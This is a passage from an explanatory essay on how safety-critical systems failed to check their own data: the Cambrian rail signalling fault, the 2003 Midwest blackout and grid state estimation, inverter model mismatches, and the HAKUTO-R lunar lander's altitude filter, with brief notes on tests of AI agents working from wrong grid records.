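The Operation thread probably stopped because of a corrupted database entry. GEST stored the location of each restriction in two formats, one for the terminal and one for the RBC, and used an identity code to match them. In the laboratory, the thread stopped if it read the database and couldn't find a matching pair of codes. RAIB could not confirm that this had happened at Machynlleth, because the staff had deleted the database and overwritten the event logs while restoring the service. It is more certain that a stopped Operation thread caused what the screen showed, because no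 other failure in the tests matched what people had observed.

### The checks that missed it

The half-second messages tested the connections on either side of the Operation thread but not the thread itself. Another check in the server should have kept the unlock button inactive if the RBC's data differed from the signallers' entries, but the same fault made it ineffective. In the tests, the failure also made the message "unknown exception" appear briefly on a terminal in the equipment room, where nobody normally works. Neither the signallers' training nor the manual mentioned such messages.

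The screen would have given one clue. In a normal restart, the flags turn red, disappear and come back one at a time as the restrictions load. With the Operation thread stopped, they all come back at once, already green. The signallers weren't required to watch the flags reload, and there is no evidence that they noticed anything odd. Any attempt to enter or change a restriction would have produced an error message, so a harmless trial entry after each restart could have exposed the fault.

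Logs elsewhere in the system contradicted the screen. Brown (2021), an RAIB inspector, notes in the presentation *Investigating Software Failures* that a maintenance log confirmed the RBC held no restrictions and that the train's log recorded none being transmitted. Nothing automatically compared these logs with the screen.

The designers had counted on the signallers to provide the independent check. European rail standards use safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. Speed information needed SIL 4, which means about one dangerous failure in a billion hours of operation. GEST was only a SIL 2 system, so Ansaldo STS had signallers compare its display with the printed list to reach the required level. RAIB points out that this could work only if the display didn't depend on the process that uploaded the restrictions. Both depended on the Operation thread, so even more careful signallers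 would have seen the same seven green flags.

The only remaining check was the drivers, who had to read about temporary restrictions in a weekly notice and report any missing from their displays. Three of the four drivers didn't report the missing restrictions. RAIB suggests that drivers' reliance on the cab display may override what they remember from the notice. At many of the seven places, trains had to slow down anyway for a station or a permanent limit, which made the omission less dangerous and probably harder to notice.

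Rail Technology Magazine's *RAIB to investigate Cambrian line ERTMS failure* (2018) describes the restrictions that the fourth driver noticed were missing as longstanding. The one near Llanaber dated from 2014, although industry standards normally limit temporary restrictions to six months. Network Rail, which owns the line, had kept them while it planned to close or upgrade the crossings. This breach of the standard probably helped to reveal the fault, because drivers had known the restrictions for years. If the missing restriction had been imposed the day before for a cracked rail, drivers would have been much less likely to notice its absence, and the danger would have been greater.

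### The safety case and the French version

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The safety case for GEST relied heavily on a French project. Ansaldo STS had adapted software from a Spanish high-speed line for both the Cambrian lines and a new French high-speed line to Strasbourg. The Cambrian safety report stated that the French version met its safety requirements and that the changes for Wales preserved this, but it didn't mention that the French design was unfinished.

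Before the French line opened, its RBC was changed to store temporary restrictions in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents through a restart. This was done for convenience, because track maintenance staff on that line used the GEST terminal at a separate location and would otherwise have had to verify the restrictions for the signallers after every restart. The change also happened to remove the danger. Ansaldo STS could have made the same change to the Cambrian RBC, even after it was in service, but considered this unnecessary because the Welsh signallers checked the screen. The Cambrian safety case was also out of date, because it still relied on the French design from before the change.

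The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came close to finding the problem. It asked for proof of a full independent assessment of the French version and put the request in its most serious category. Ansaldo STS replied that there was no separate safety case for GEST, because the French railway company SNCF hadn't required one, and sent SNCF's review of the whole signalling system instead. The assessor accepted this and closed the matter before the French line was in service. Network Rail also reviewed the documents, but RAIB thinks it probably lacked the experience to examine them closely enough.

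The requirements stated that the screen must always agree with the data from the RBC, but not that this data had to take a different path from the upload. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements and colleagues in Spain wrote the program, probably without knowing that the two paths had to be separate. The test for agreement between the screen and the RBC didn't cover a failure inside the server.

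RAIB concluded that a rigorous safety case for GEST as a product would probably have exposed the weakness. Hitachi maintains that such a safety case wasn't possible because GEST ran on commercial hardware and software. It also may not have been enough, since the hazard analysis had already included incorrect restrictions on the display but did not identify the shared thread. A safety case would have helped only if its writers had traced how the data got to the screen. Brown adds that independent assessors work from samples and don't examine the programming in detail, and that commercial pressure can bias a safety case towards justifying the product.

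### Reading back from the point of effect

The general remedy is an end-to-end check, which reads a value back from the place where it takes effect. For a speed restriction, it would have five steps:

1. After a command or a restart, clear all earlier confirmations from the screen.
2. Request the current value from the place where it takes effect, by a path that the command didn't use.
3. Check that the answer is newer than the command or restart.
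4. Compare it with a separate record of what was ordered.
5. Keep the trains stopped if the answer is missing, old or different.

The first step alone would have exposed the fault at Machynlleth, because the terminal would have had no flags to display. The last step matters because a failed system may send nothing, and the GEST terminal in effect treated the lack of updates as a sign that nothing was wrong. RAIB's chief inspector, Simon French, similarly concluded that digital railways must detect their own failures and report them to the people who need to know.

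Where to check the restrictions depends on which failures the check should catch. Reading the RBC's memory would have revealed that the restrictions were missing, but it can't reveal a fault in the radio link. Reading the display in a moving cab tests the whole chain, but sending a test train takes time and proves only that the restrictions arrived on that run. AI agents face the same choice when they check the results of their own tool calls. A read-back also can't show that the order itself was right, because if a signaller enters a restriction for the wrong kilometre, every copy will contain the same error.

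Network Rail introduced checks of this kind soon after the incident. At first, staff had to enter all restrictions by hand after a restart and verify them with a test train. Later they restarted the RBC a second time, checked the upload and verified it independently in the maintenance log. They also checked daily that the restrictions were reaching trains.

HS1, the high-speed line between London and the Channel Tunnel, avoids the problem by keeping its speed restrictions in the interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting train movements. After a restart, the control system loads its display from the interlocking, so the signallers see the restrictions it holds. HS1 described this design in its response to the regulator, which Stewart (2020) reproduces.

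The permanent solution on the Cambrian lines was the French one. Stewart (2024) reports that the RBC has kept temporary restrictions in non-volatile memory since May 2022, so GEST no longer has to reload them. Preventing the known failure this way is better than detecting it after the restrictions have been lost, though a read-back would still be useful against failures that nobody has foreseen. Tests showed that the 2017 failure could no longer occur, but the broader claim that the software is safe rests mainly on compliance with development standards. The tests are stronger evidence than compliance, because the first system had also been assessed under earlier editions of those standards.

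### The recommendations and their status

RAIB made five recommendations. The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, now lists all of them as implemented or closed.

| Recommendation | Addressed to | Status | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set out the client's duties when buying safety-critical software | Network Rail | Closed, March 2023 | New industry standard |
| 2. Review how the company designs and validates such software | Hitachi STS | Implemented, December 2020 | Review of its safety processes |
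| 3. Collect and share lessons from software failures | Network Rail | Closed, March 2024 | Online library of case studies |
| 4. Preserve data for investigations | Network Rail and Hitachi STS | Implemented, May 2021 | Instructions for saving data before a restart |
| 5. Ensure correct restrictions after a restart, to SIL 4 | Hitachi STS | Closed, March 2024 | Non-volatile memory in the RBC |

The evidence behind these entries varies. Only the fifth involved an equipment change that somebody could test against the original failure. For the second, the regulator asked Hitachi for more detail, then relied on the company's own account of its improved procedures. According to Stewart (2023), the standard written for the first recommendation mostly collects practices that companies should already have been following, and Network Rail was still developing guidance on how to apply it. The standard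 may help future clients ask where a display gets its data, but its publication doesn't show that they now do so.

Stewart (2021) describes the fourth as a maintenance instruction for extracting data after a dangerous failure from systems that don't save it automatically. If the technician had had such an instruction in 2017, RAIB could have checked whether the database was corrupt.

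## The 2003 blackout and error checking in power grid models

On the Cambrian lines, nothing automatically compared the signallers' screen with the logs that contradicted it. Power grid operators have software that makes this kind of comparison every few minutes. On August 14, 2003, this software twice reacted to a wrong entry in a model of the grid in the American Midwest, hours before a blackout began in the same region. The blackout left 50 million people without power in eight US states and Canada, according to *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* (Shepard, 2003). The agents that afternoon were mostly people in control rooms, but they depended on digital models as much as automatic controllers do.

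### Estimating the state of a grid

A grid operator needs to know the voltage at every junction and the flow on every line. Meters measure only some of these quantities, and their readings never agree perfectly. State estimation combines the readings with a model of the network to find the most likely state of the whole grid. The model contains the lines' electrical properties and the network's topology, meaning which lines, power plants and other equipment are connected at that moment.

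The usual method is weighted least squares. Let zᵢ be the reading of meter i, σᵢ its standard error, and hᵢ(x) the reading that the model predicts if the grid is in state x. The software looks for the state that minimises

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ².

Each term is a squared residual divided by the square of the meter's standard error, so a meter with twice the standard error counts a quarter as much. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the state with the lowest J is the most likely one. The topology is built into the functions hᵢ, so the method treats the connections as known and the readings as uncertain.

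Operators then use the estimate for contingency analysis, a set of simulations that each remove one line or power plant and show what would overload. The rules in 2003 required operators to keep the grid able to survive any single loss of this kind and, if it no longer could, to restore that ability within 30 minutes.

### Testing the readings against each other

*Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022) describes the standard tests for bad readings. If all the meters are working normally, the lowest value of J follows a chi-square distribution. Its degrees of freedom equal the redundancy, m − n, where m is the number of measurements and n the number of unknowns. If J exceeds the 99% limit of that distribution, something is probably wrong, although J will also exceed the limit about once in a hundred runs when the data are sound.

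To find the culprit, the software calculates normalised residuals. It divides each residual by the standard deviation that this residual should have, which is the square root of the matching diagonal entry of

Ω = R − H(HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹Hᵀ.

Here R holds the variances of the meters' errors, and H describes how much each predicted reading changes with the state. If the largest normalised residual exceeds a threshold, commonly 3, the software flags that meter as suspect. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) describes removing the suspect reading, or correcting it by its estimated error, and repeating the estimation until no normalised residual exceeds the threshold.

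In the smallest useful example, three meters measure the same power flow, each with a standard error of 1 megawatt (MW). They read 100, 101 and 107 MW. With equal weights, the estimate is the average, 102.7 MW.

| Reading | Residual | Residual squared | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.67 | 7.11 | −3.27 |
| 101 | −1.67 | 2.78 | −2.04 |
| 107 | +4.33 | 18.78 | +5.31 |

The squares add up to 28.7. With three measurements and one unknown there are two degrees of freedom, and the 99% limit is 9.2, so the readings conflict far more than chance would explain. The meter that reads 107 has the largest normalised residual. The residual of the meter that reads 100 also exceeds the threshold of 3, but only because the high reading has pulled the estimate upwards, which is why the software removes one reading at a time. Without the 107, the estimate is 100.5 and the squares add up to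 0.5, well below the new limit of 6.6.

Suppose there are only two meters, reading 100 and 107. The estimate is 103.5 and J is 24.5, again far above 6.6, but both normalised residuals are 4.95 in size, so the test shows that the meters conflict but not which one is wrong. With a single meter, the estimate equals the reading, so the residual is zero whether or not the reading is right.

The test also relies on most of the meters being correct. If the true flow is 100 and the meters read 100, 106 and 107, the software will discard the only correct reading. Two meters could both be wrong in this way if they shared a fault, as the two regulators in Lawrence did. This kind of estimation uses only the latest set of readings, whereas the filters in drones and spacecraft compare each reading with a prediction based on earlier ones.

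Redundancy varies from place to place in a real grid, and it determines how much of a meter's error appears in that meter's own residual. The share is two-thirds with three equal meters, half with two, and zero with one. Qianxue Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, calculated this share for a simulated local network with many solar plants. The median for the plants' reports of their own output was 1%, so if a plant reported 100 kilowatts too much, its residual would typically change by about one kilowatt.

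### When the connections in the model are wrong

Since the method takes the topology as given, a wrong line status can make accurate meters appear faulty. Suppose two identical lines carry power to a town, and one has just failed. The other carries all 100 MW, but the model still has both lines in service and splits the flow equally. Three accurate meters read 100 MW on the working line, 0 on the failed line and 100 at the town. The best fit is 50 MW on each line, which leaves a residual of +50 at the working line's meter, −50 at the failed line's meter and 0 at the town.

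J is very large, so the chi-square test detects a problem. The normalised residuals then point to the two line meters, although both are correct. If the software discards them, only the town's meter remains, and the estimate is still 50 MW per line, with zero residual. If each line can safely carry 80 MW, the estimate shows both lines within their limits while one is actually overloaded.

When several meters around the same line look faulty at once, one wrong line status is usually a more likely explanation than several simultaneous meter failures, but the operator still has to find out which line has the wrong status. In larger networks, the software may not reach a solution, or may reach one with an unacceptable mismatch, as happened in the Midwest in 2003.

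An error that fits the model leaves no trace. That is true of equal errors in all the meters on one flow, and more generally of any set of errors that exactly matches the change in readings that some other state of the grid would produce. (People who falsify data can exploit this, but ordinary mistakes can have the same effect.)

### What the control rooms believed on August 14

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the 2004 final report of the official inquiry, is the main source on the 2003 blackout. The blackout began in northern Ohio, on the lines of the electricity company FirstEnergy. The Midwest ISO (MISO) monitored the reliability of the wider region, including FirstEnergy's network. American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring company, shared some lines with FirstEnergy, and another organisation, PJM, monitored AEP.

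At about 12:15 p.m., MISO's state estimator produced a solution with too large a mismatch. An analyst traced it to a line that was out of service but still connected in the model, because nobody had yet set up an automatic link for that line's status. The analyst corrected the entry and had a good estimate by 1:00 p.m. and a contingency analysis by 1:07. To investigate, the analyst had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

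Staff discovered this at about 2:40 p.m. and switched the trigger back on, but the estimator failed again. A tree had put another line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, out of service at 2:02 p.m., and its status was not automatically linked to MISO's model either. An engineer identified it as the likely cause. But at 3:09 p.m. the operator on duty wrongly told the engineer that the line was in service, and the engineer spent another 20 minutes looking for a solution on that basis. A phone call to PJM confirmed that the line was out. The contingency analysis worked again at 3:41 p.m., and the tools were fully automatic by 4:04 p.m.

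Separately, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m., and the system had no alarm to report that failure. The server running it failed at 2:41. A backup server took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Both server failures automatically paged the computer staff, who restarted the main server at 3:08. Its diagnostics showed every process running, so they believed they had fixed it, but they didn't ask the operators whether alarms were coming through. Paper chart recorders in the control room kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines at the last valid values.

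During this time three of FirstEnergy's main lines touched trees and shut down: Harding–Chamberlin at 3:05 p.m., Hanna–Juniper at 3:32 and Star–South Canton at 3:41. Star–South Canton had already tripped briefly at 2:27.

| Time (p.m.) | MISO | FirstEnergy | AEP and PJM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:32 | Nobody has noticed that the estimator no longer runs by itself. | Operators find no alarm for the brief trip that AEP reports, and don't pursue it. | AEP knows that Star–South Canton tripped and came back. |
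| 3:20 | The engineer still has Stuart–Atlanta in service in the model. Nobody knows that Harding–Chamberlin is out. | Operators tell AEP that they have no alarms and so see no problem. | AEP decides to treat the trip data from its own substation as a "fluke". |
| 3:36 | Operators warn FirstEnergy what would happen if Hanna–Juniper failed, unaware that it has. | Operators begin to suspect trouble, but on somebody else's system. | AEP and PJM plan to relieve Star–South Canton, also unaware that Hanna–Juniper is out. |
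| 3:48–3:56 | Operators wonder whether Star–South Canton is back, because their flow figures differ from PJM's. | Operators know that two lines are out but think AEP has the main problem. | PJM tells FirstEnergy that another line, Sammis–Star, seems to be overloaded. |

Sammis–Star failed at 4:06 p.m., and the cascade spread from there.

Both control rooms had the correct information. FirstEnergy's computers kept collecting mostly valid data about its lines and sending them to MISO and AEP. Without alarms, its operators would have had to search through many screens to find the changes, and they didn't know that they needed to. As on the Cambrian screen, a lack of updates looked the same as a lack of changes. MISO received the signal that circuit breakers on the Harding–Chamberlin line had opened, but its display showed breakers and not lines, and its staff didn't link the breakers to the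 line until that evening.

Callers also gave FirstEnergy several chances to discover the failure. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, faulted the operators for taking about an hour and a half to suspect the alarm system. However, each caller knew only part of what was happening, and one report was misleading. At 3:45 a tree-trimming crew reported a fault that it had just seen, but named the Eastlake–Juniper line instead of the nearby Hanna–Juniper line. The operator could see power flowing on Eastlake–Juniper.

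It is uncertain how much a working estimator would have helped. The task force simulated more than 800 possible failures and found that, until 3:05 p.m., the grid could have survived any one of them. After Harding–Chamberlin failed, a contingency analysis would have shown that losing Hanna–Juniper would overload another line. Hanna–Juniper failed 26 minutes later. By about 3:46, the only way to avert the blackout was to cut off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late. Operators would have had to deliberately black out many customers on the advice of a tool that MISO still regarded as under development. A warning at 3:05 would have given them only a small chance of doing so in time.

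The residuals revealed both errors in MISO's model, but several later steps went wrong. The estimator was left switched off after the repair, the new failure took most of an hour to explain, and an operator's mistaken belief about a line was trusted over the evidence for 20 minutes.

### Trees and line ratings

Even a perfect estimate would not have included the height of the trees, which was the most important fact. The Harding–Chamberlin line was carrying only 44% of its rated load when it failed, and the Hanna–Juniper line 88%. Lines sag as they heat up, and a rating is meant to keep them a safe distance above the ground. It is calculated on the assumption that nothing has grown into the space below.

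FirstEnergy did check its lines physically, with crews flying over each one twice a year. In spring 2003 they noted fewer problems than in the two previous years. The task force concluded that crews can't reliably determine from the air how far a tree is from the line above it, and that the company also needed ground patrols.

FirstEnergy also based its ratings for many lines on an optimistic cooling wind of 6.3 feet per second. In parts of the Akron area, the wind after 3:00 p.m. was between 0 and 2 feet per second. The task force didn't regard this as the cause of the three failures, because the trees were tall enough to touch lines that were within their limits.

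Residuals can't reveal a wrong line rating, because the model doesn't use ratings to predict meter readings. Operators use ratings only to decide how to act on the model's estimate. Wrong ratings also affect AI tools for grids. Xia cites a 2026 test of TwinGridShield, a program that checks a language model's proposed actions against a simulated grid. When the line ratings were 20% too high, the program accepted 30% of the unsafe actions.

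### Solar, wind and battery plants that differ from their models

Grid companies also need models of what power plants will do in the first seconds after a fault, such as a short circuit on a line. Solar, battery and most modern wind plants connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters whose behaviour depends largely on software settings. One setting determines how far the voltage must drop before the inverter switches to a mode for staying connected through the disturbance. If the model's value differs from the plant's, a simulation may show the plant supporting the grid when it would actually cut its output.

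NERC (2025) examined ten large disturbances since 2016 in which such plants unexpectedly reduced their output, by nearly 15,000 MW in total. About two-thirds of that reduction occurred between 2020 and 2024. NERC listed poor models and poor studies among the contributing causes. Planners' simulations had not predicted the events, and NERC could not reproduce them in its studies afterwards.

In June 2024 NERC issued an alert, *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies*, that urged plant owners to review the settings installed in the field and correct their models. It also asked them for data, but so few had answered by September that NERC extended the deadline to November. Many owners didn't have basic information about their plants on hand, and some relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the forms.

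NERC then compared the settings that owners reported for 150 plants with the models the owners had submitted and with the versions of those models in the shared model of the whole interconnected grid.

| Setting | Field value matches owner's model file | Field value matches shared grid model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to changes in grid frequency | 87% | 87% |
| Strength of the response when frequency is high | 40% | 30% |
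| Strength of the response when frequency is low | 41% | 46% |
| Frequency below which it responds | 42% | 35% |
| Frequency above which it responds | 40% | 33% |
| Low voltage at which ride-through mode starts | 38% | 27% |
| High voltage at which ride-through mode starts | 52% | 37% |

The models usually predicted correctly whether a plant would respond to frequency, but usually got the timing and strength of the response wrong. Two records of the same model matched each other much more often than they matched the plant. For the low-voltage threshold, the value that owners typed in from their model matched their model file in 93% of cases but the reported field setting in only 35%. A company that checked its model only against another copy of the model would have found almost nothing wrong.

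The "field" values behind these percentages are what owners reported, and NERC didn't send anyone to read the settings from the inverters. Given how much trouble owners had finding the data, some of the reported values may be wrong and the models right. The percentages also don't show how far apart the mismatched values were, or how many of the mismatches would change a simulation's outcome, so they are strong evidence that the records conflict but weaker evidence of how the plants would behave.

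A second version of a model could at least help planners notice where the two conflict. Federal rules call for both a standard model and a manufacturer-specific one, but RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters' Information Not Up to Date* reports that only 7% of owners submit both.

NERC followed up in May 2025 with its strongest type of alert, *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025). It urges planners to compare existing plants' performance in the field with that of their models, and owners to record every change to a plant in its model. It mentions firmware updates because an update can reset an inverter's controls to factory defaults, which can make the model stale even though nobody meant to change a setting. Companies had to report by August 2025 whether they followed these practices, but NERC can't penalise them if they don't.

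Binding standards for model verification and validation are on the way. According to the *IBRWG Update* (2026) from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, NERC sent them to the federal energy regulator in November 2025, and the regulator was still reviewing them in February 2026. Texas RE (2025), which oversees reliability in Texas, explains that verification in these standards means checking a model's structure and values against documents about the equipment's design and settings, and validation means comparing simulated results with measurements. (The National Academies use "verification" in a different sense.) Validation matters more for finding divergence because the documents can be wrong too, as they were for PG&E's Line 147.

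Recent losses of this kind in Texas have been smaller, with none exceeding 500 MW in 2025, according to ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026). Better equipment or faults in less sensitive places could explain that, so it doesn't show that the models have improved. The stakes are still growing, because solar, wind and battery projects make up 83% of the capacity waiting to connect to two large regional grids, according to *Inadequate Inverter Performance and Modeling*, a 2026 risk assessment by MRO, the reliability organisation for central North America.

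### AI agents with wrong grid data

Automatic controllers trained by trial and error in simulation are directly exposed to such mismatches. Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, trained one for a local grid in northern Germany. Using measurements from only a tenth of the grid's connection points, it decides when to turn down solar panels, car chargers and heat pumps to keep voltages and line loads within limits. The study used the grid's real layout but simulated its operating conditions.

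The controller reduced the total size of the violations by 98.9% with accurate data and by 98.8% with random errors in the meters. The researchers then trained a controller on a grid model in which the properties of each line were off by a random amount, typically about 5%, and tested it on the correct grid. The reduction fell to 79.6%, and the share of violations the system failed to detect rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

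A wrong model causes errors in the same direction every time, whereas the direction of errors from meter noise changes from moment to moment. In this case the model apparently made the lowest voltages look higher than they were, so the controller intervened too little. The experiment used only one grid and one set of wrong values, and a different set might have made the controller intervene too much. Hoppe and colleagues still found that the controller was much better than no control.

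Language models can have trouble with wrong premises even when all the relevant facts are in the question. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten models on questions about power grids, without giving them any tools. In one question, a line has failed and an unreliable report suggests that this has cut off part of the grid. The model has to work out how much emergency generation that area needs, and should first determine whether it is cut off at all. The models answered 55% of such questions correctly on average. That average includes several small models. The best model, GPT-5.4, which is no longer among the newest, scored 87.5%. An agent in a control room would also have tools, so the results are weak evidence of whether it would check a doubtful report.

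Xia tested that more directly in November 2026, using a simulated network in which an agent receives requests to let solar plants export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. A request is safe if every voltage stays within 5% of its nominal value. The agent gets its information about the grid from a state estimate and a simulation built from the company's records. Xia put errors into those records and first measured how many unsafe requests an automatic checker would approve.

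| Error in the records | Simulation only | With residual tests | With smart meters and a trial step too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar plant listed on the wrong phase | 43% | 42% | 12% |
| Resistance and reactance of a line too low | 24% | 24% | 10% |
| Inverter's voltage control listed as on, but off | 12% | 12% | 3% |
| Transformer setting one step off | 19% | 14% | 1% |
| Capacitors listed as off, but on | 0% | 0% | 0% |
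| Switches listed in the wrong position | 44% | 0% | 0% |

The residual tests stopped every unsafe request when the recorded switch positions were wrong, because a large part of the network was then connected differently from the model. They also blocked every safe request until somebody corrected the record. Alternating current travels on three wires, called phases, and a small solar plant usually connects to one. The tests did almost nothing when the recorded phase was wrong. The estimator fills gaps between meters with rough forecasts of customers' demand, which can be off by 30%, and that uncertainty hides small conflicts between records and readings.

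The checker in the last column also reads the voltage from up to four smart meters near the plants, adds the rise that the simulation predicts and compares the sum with the limit. For example, with a limit of 1.05 times the nominal voltage and a predicted rise of 0.012, an estimated voltage of 1.030 would pass, but a metered voltage of 1.041 would stop the request. If the request passes, the checker allows a quarter or half of the increase and compares the actual rise with the prediction. This is like moving the water company's valve slightly and watching the flow.

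The remaining failures with wrong phases occur partly because the company's list of which meter is on which phase comes from the same source as the simulation, so an error in that source also affects how the checker interprets the meter. The trial step depends less on the list, but meter noise can hide the voltage change from a small step. The checker also rejected 22% of safe requests when all the records were correct. Xia chose requests close to the limit to make the test hard, so the approval and false alarm rates would not be typical of daily operation.

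Xia then let three Claude models decide on the requests, with access to the estimate, the simulation and the smart meters. The models read the meters in 89–100% of cases, although nothing required them to. When the records listed wrong phases, a simple program that trusted the estimate caused violations in 13 of 23 unsafe requests. Claude Haiku 5.5 caused violations in four, Sonnet 5.5 in one and Opus 5.5 in none. With written instructions on how to check, these numbers changed to one, four and two, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Even when the records were correct, the models released only 68–76% of the power that was safe to release.

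When Xia offered the automatic checker as a tool, Haiku used it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Requiring the checker's approval didn't reduce the number of violations. Nearly all the violations came from wrong phase records, in requests the checker had approved.

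## A lunar lander and delivery drones that misjudged their height

An aircraft or spacecraft often has only one or two instruments that measure its height, too few to cross-check the way a grid operator does, so its software compares each reading with a prediction. If the reading and the prediction disagree badly, the software has to choose between them, and either choice can destroy the vehicle. In April 2023, a lunar lander's software rejected correct height readings and kept a wrong prediction. In December 2024, the software of two delivery drones accepted wrong readings and stopped the motors in mid-air.

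### How a navigation filter works

Engineers call this kind of software a navigation filter. Most of these filters use a method that Rudolf Kalman published in 1960 and NASA extended for the Apollo flights to the Moon. *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025) gives the equations for any number of quantities, which reduce to simple arithmetic for height alone.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a lander is 5,050 metres above the ground and descending at 50 metres a second. Once a second, the filter goes through three steps:

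1. It predicts the new height from the old height and the speed, which gives h = 5,000 metres. It also calculates the prediction's variance P, the square of its standard error. If the standard error is 30 metres, P is 900.
2. It compares the prediction with the reading z from a laser rangefinder. If z is 5,100 metres, the residual r = z − h is 100 metres. The rangefinder has a standard error of 40 metres and so a variance R of 1,600. The expected variance of the residual is S = P + R = 2,500, so a typical residual is about 50 metres.
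3. It blends the two into a new estimate, h + Kr, where K = P / S. Here K is 0.36, so the estimate moves up by 36 metres to 5,036.

As the prediction becomes less certain relative to the instrument, K gets closer to 1 and the estimate gets closer to the reading. The combined estimate is more accurate than either source alone, with a variance of (1 − K)P = 576 and a standard error of 24 metres.

The filter would have calculated the same standard error of 24 metres if the rangefinder had measured 5,000 or 5,200 metres. Carpenter and D'Souza point out that engineers can calculate all the variances of Kalman's original filter before they have any readings. The standard error therefore shows how accurate the estimate should be if the filter's assumptions are correct, and it can stay small even when the estimate is far off.

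### Rejecting a reading

False readings cause trouble in the third step. If a fault made the rangefinder return zero, the formula would lower the estimate by 0.36 × 5,000, or 1,800 metres. Designers therefore add a gate, also known as residual editing, which rejects a reading if

r² / S > L,

where L is a limit that the designers choose. With L = 9, the gate rejects any residual larger than three times its expected standard deviation, which is 150 metres in this example. The reading of 5,100 metres has a ratio of 4 and passes. If the errors are normally distributed and the variances are right, the gate rejects about one good reading in 370. Open-source navigation software from Nyx Space scales residuals by their expected variance in the same way.

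The gate tests only whether a reading fits the prediction, so it can reject an accurate one. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* describes how this happens when data arrive late, which is a particular risk with cameras because the computer has to process the images first. The lander in the example covers 200 metres in four seconds, so a height reading that was exact when taken would fail the gate if it arrived four seconds late.

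NASA has used well-designed filters of this type on well over a hundred Space Shuttle flights and dozens of earlier missions, and Carpenter and D'Souza write that nobody has ever attributed a failure to one.

### HAKUTO-R Mission 1

The Japanese company ispace launched its first lunar lander in December 2022, on a flight called HAKUTO-R Mission 1. ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) reconstructs the landing attempt from flight data. The lander began its descent from an altitude of about 100 km at 12:40 a.m. Japanese time on April 26, 2023, heading for a site inside a large crater called Atlas. When the lander crossed the crater's rim, the ground below dropped by about 3 km, and the measured height rose sharply.

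The software's height estimate did not rise with the sensor's reading. The gap between them was larger than the software allowed, so it classified the reading as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor's height data from then on. ispace had added this function to keep the lander stable if the sensor failed.

At the scheduled landing time, about 1:43 a.m., the lander was upright and moving at less than one metre a second, as planned. The software estimated its height as zero, but the lander was about 5 km above the ground. At one metre a second, the rest of the descent would have taken 83 minutes. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, reports that radio amateurs tracking the lander's transmissions had already concluded that it ended in free fall, which supports ispace's account.

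The cliff explains only about 3 km of the 5 km error. Without height readings, any error in the estimated speed also adds to the height error over time, which may account for some of the rest.

A rangefinder measures the distance to whatever is below it, so the reading can change because the lander climbs or descends or because the ground beneath it rises or falls. The software evidently did not allow for a cliff of this size. Mehta reports that Ryo Ujiie, ispace's technology chief, said the company had chosen the Atlas site only a month before launch. The previous site was on a plain, Lacus Somniorum, and ispace had tested that landing extensively. SpacePolicyOnline's *Japanese Lunar Lander Hakuto-R M1 Failed Due to Software Error* (2023) dates the change of site to February 2021, but that was the date of the design review, and the change came after the review, according to ispace's statement.

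ispace concluded that its simulations had not adequately represented the terrain along the new route. Over a plain, a working sensor would never report a sudden jump of 3 km, so any such jump in a simulation would have been a real fault, and rejecting it would have been correct. Smith's objection to simulation applies here almost literally, because ispace had tested the software against a model of a different part of the Moon.

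The end of the flight provided more evidence that the height estimate was wrong. A lander at height zero and still descending should touch the ground almost at once. After another minute without contact, either the estimated height or the estimated speed had to be wrong. ispace doesn't mention any check for this.

### How the sensor could get back in

ispace's statement doesn't give the filter's settings, but the invented figures show how large the obstacle was. A jump of 3,000 metres gives r² / S = 9,000,000 / 2,500 = 3,600, which is 400 times the limit. If nothing changes, the gate will reject every later reading too.

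Designers can solve this by letting the uncertainty grow. While the filter rejects readings, nothing corrects its prediction, so P should increase. Suppose that the estimated speed has a standard error of u metres a second. After t seconds, this adds a standard error of ut metres to the height, and

S = 2,500 + u²t².

The gate accepts a residual of 3,000 metres when S reaches 9,000,000 / 9, or one million, which happens when ut is about 1,000 metres.

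| Standard error of the speed | Time until the gate accepts the rangefinder again |
|---|---|
| 10 metres a second | 100 seconds |
| 5 metres a second | 200 seconds |
| 1 metre a second | 17 minutes |
| 0.1 metres a second | 2.8 hours |

By then K is 0.998, so the filter adopts almost the whole reading at once. A filter that assumes a very accurate speed takes so long to reach this point that the lander will probably run out of fuel first. However, the table leaves out uncertainty about the ground. If the designers had added a standard error of 1,000 metres for the terrain around the rim, the gate would have accepted the first reading after the cliff.

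A filter can also count successive rejections. If the gate rejects one good reading in 370, it will reject three independent good readings in a row only about once in 50 million cases. A longer run of rejections almost certainly means that the prediction is wrong or the sensor has a lasting fault. After ten rejections in a row, which take one second at ten readings a second, the software could increase P and try the sensor again.

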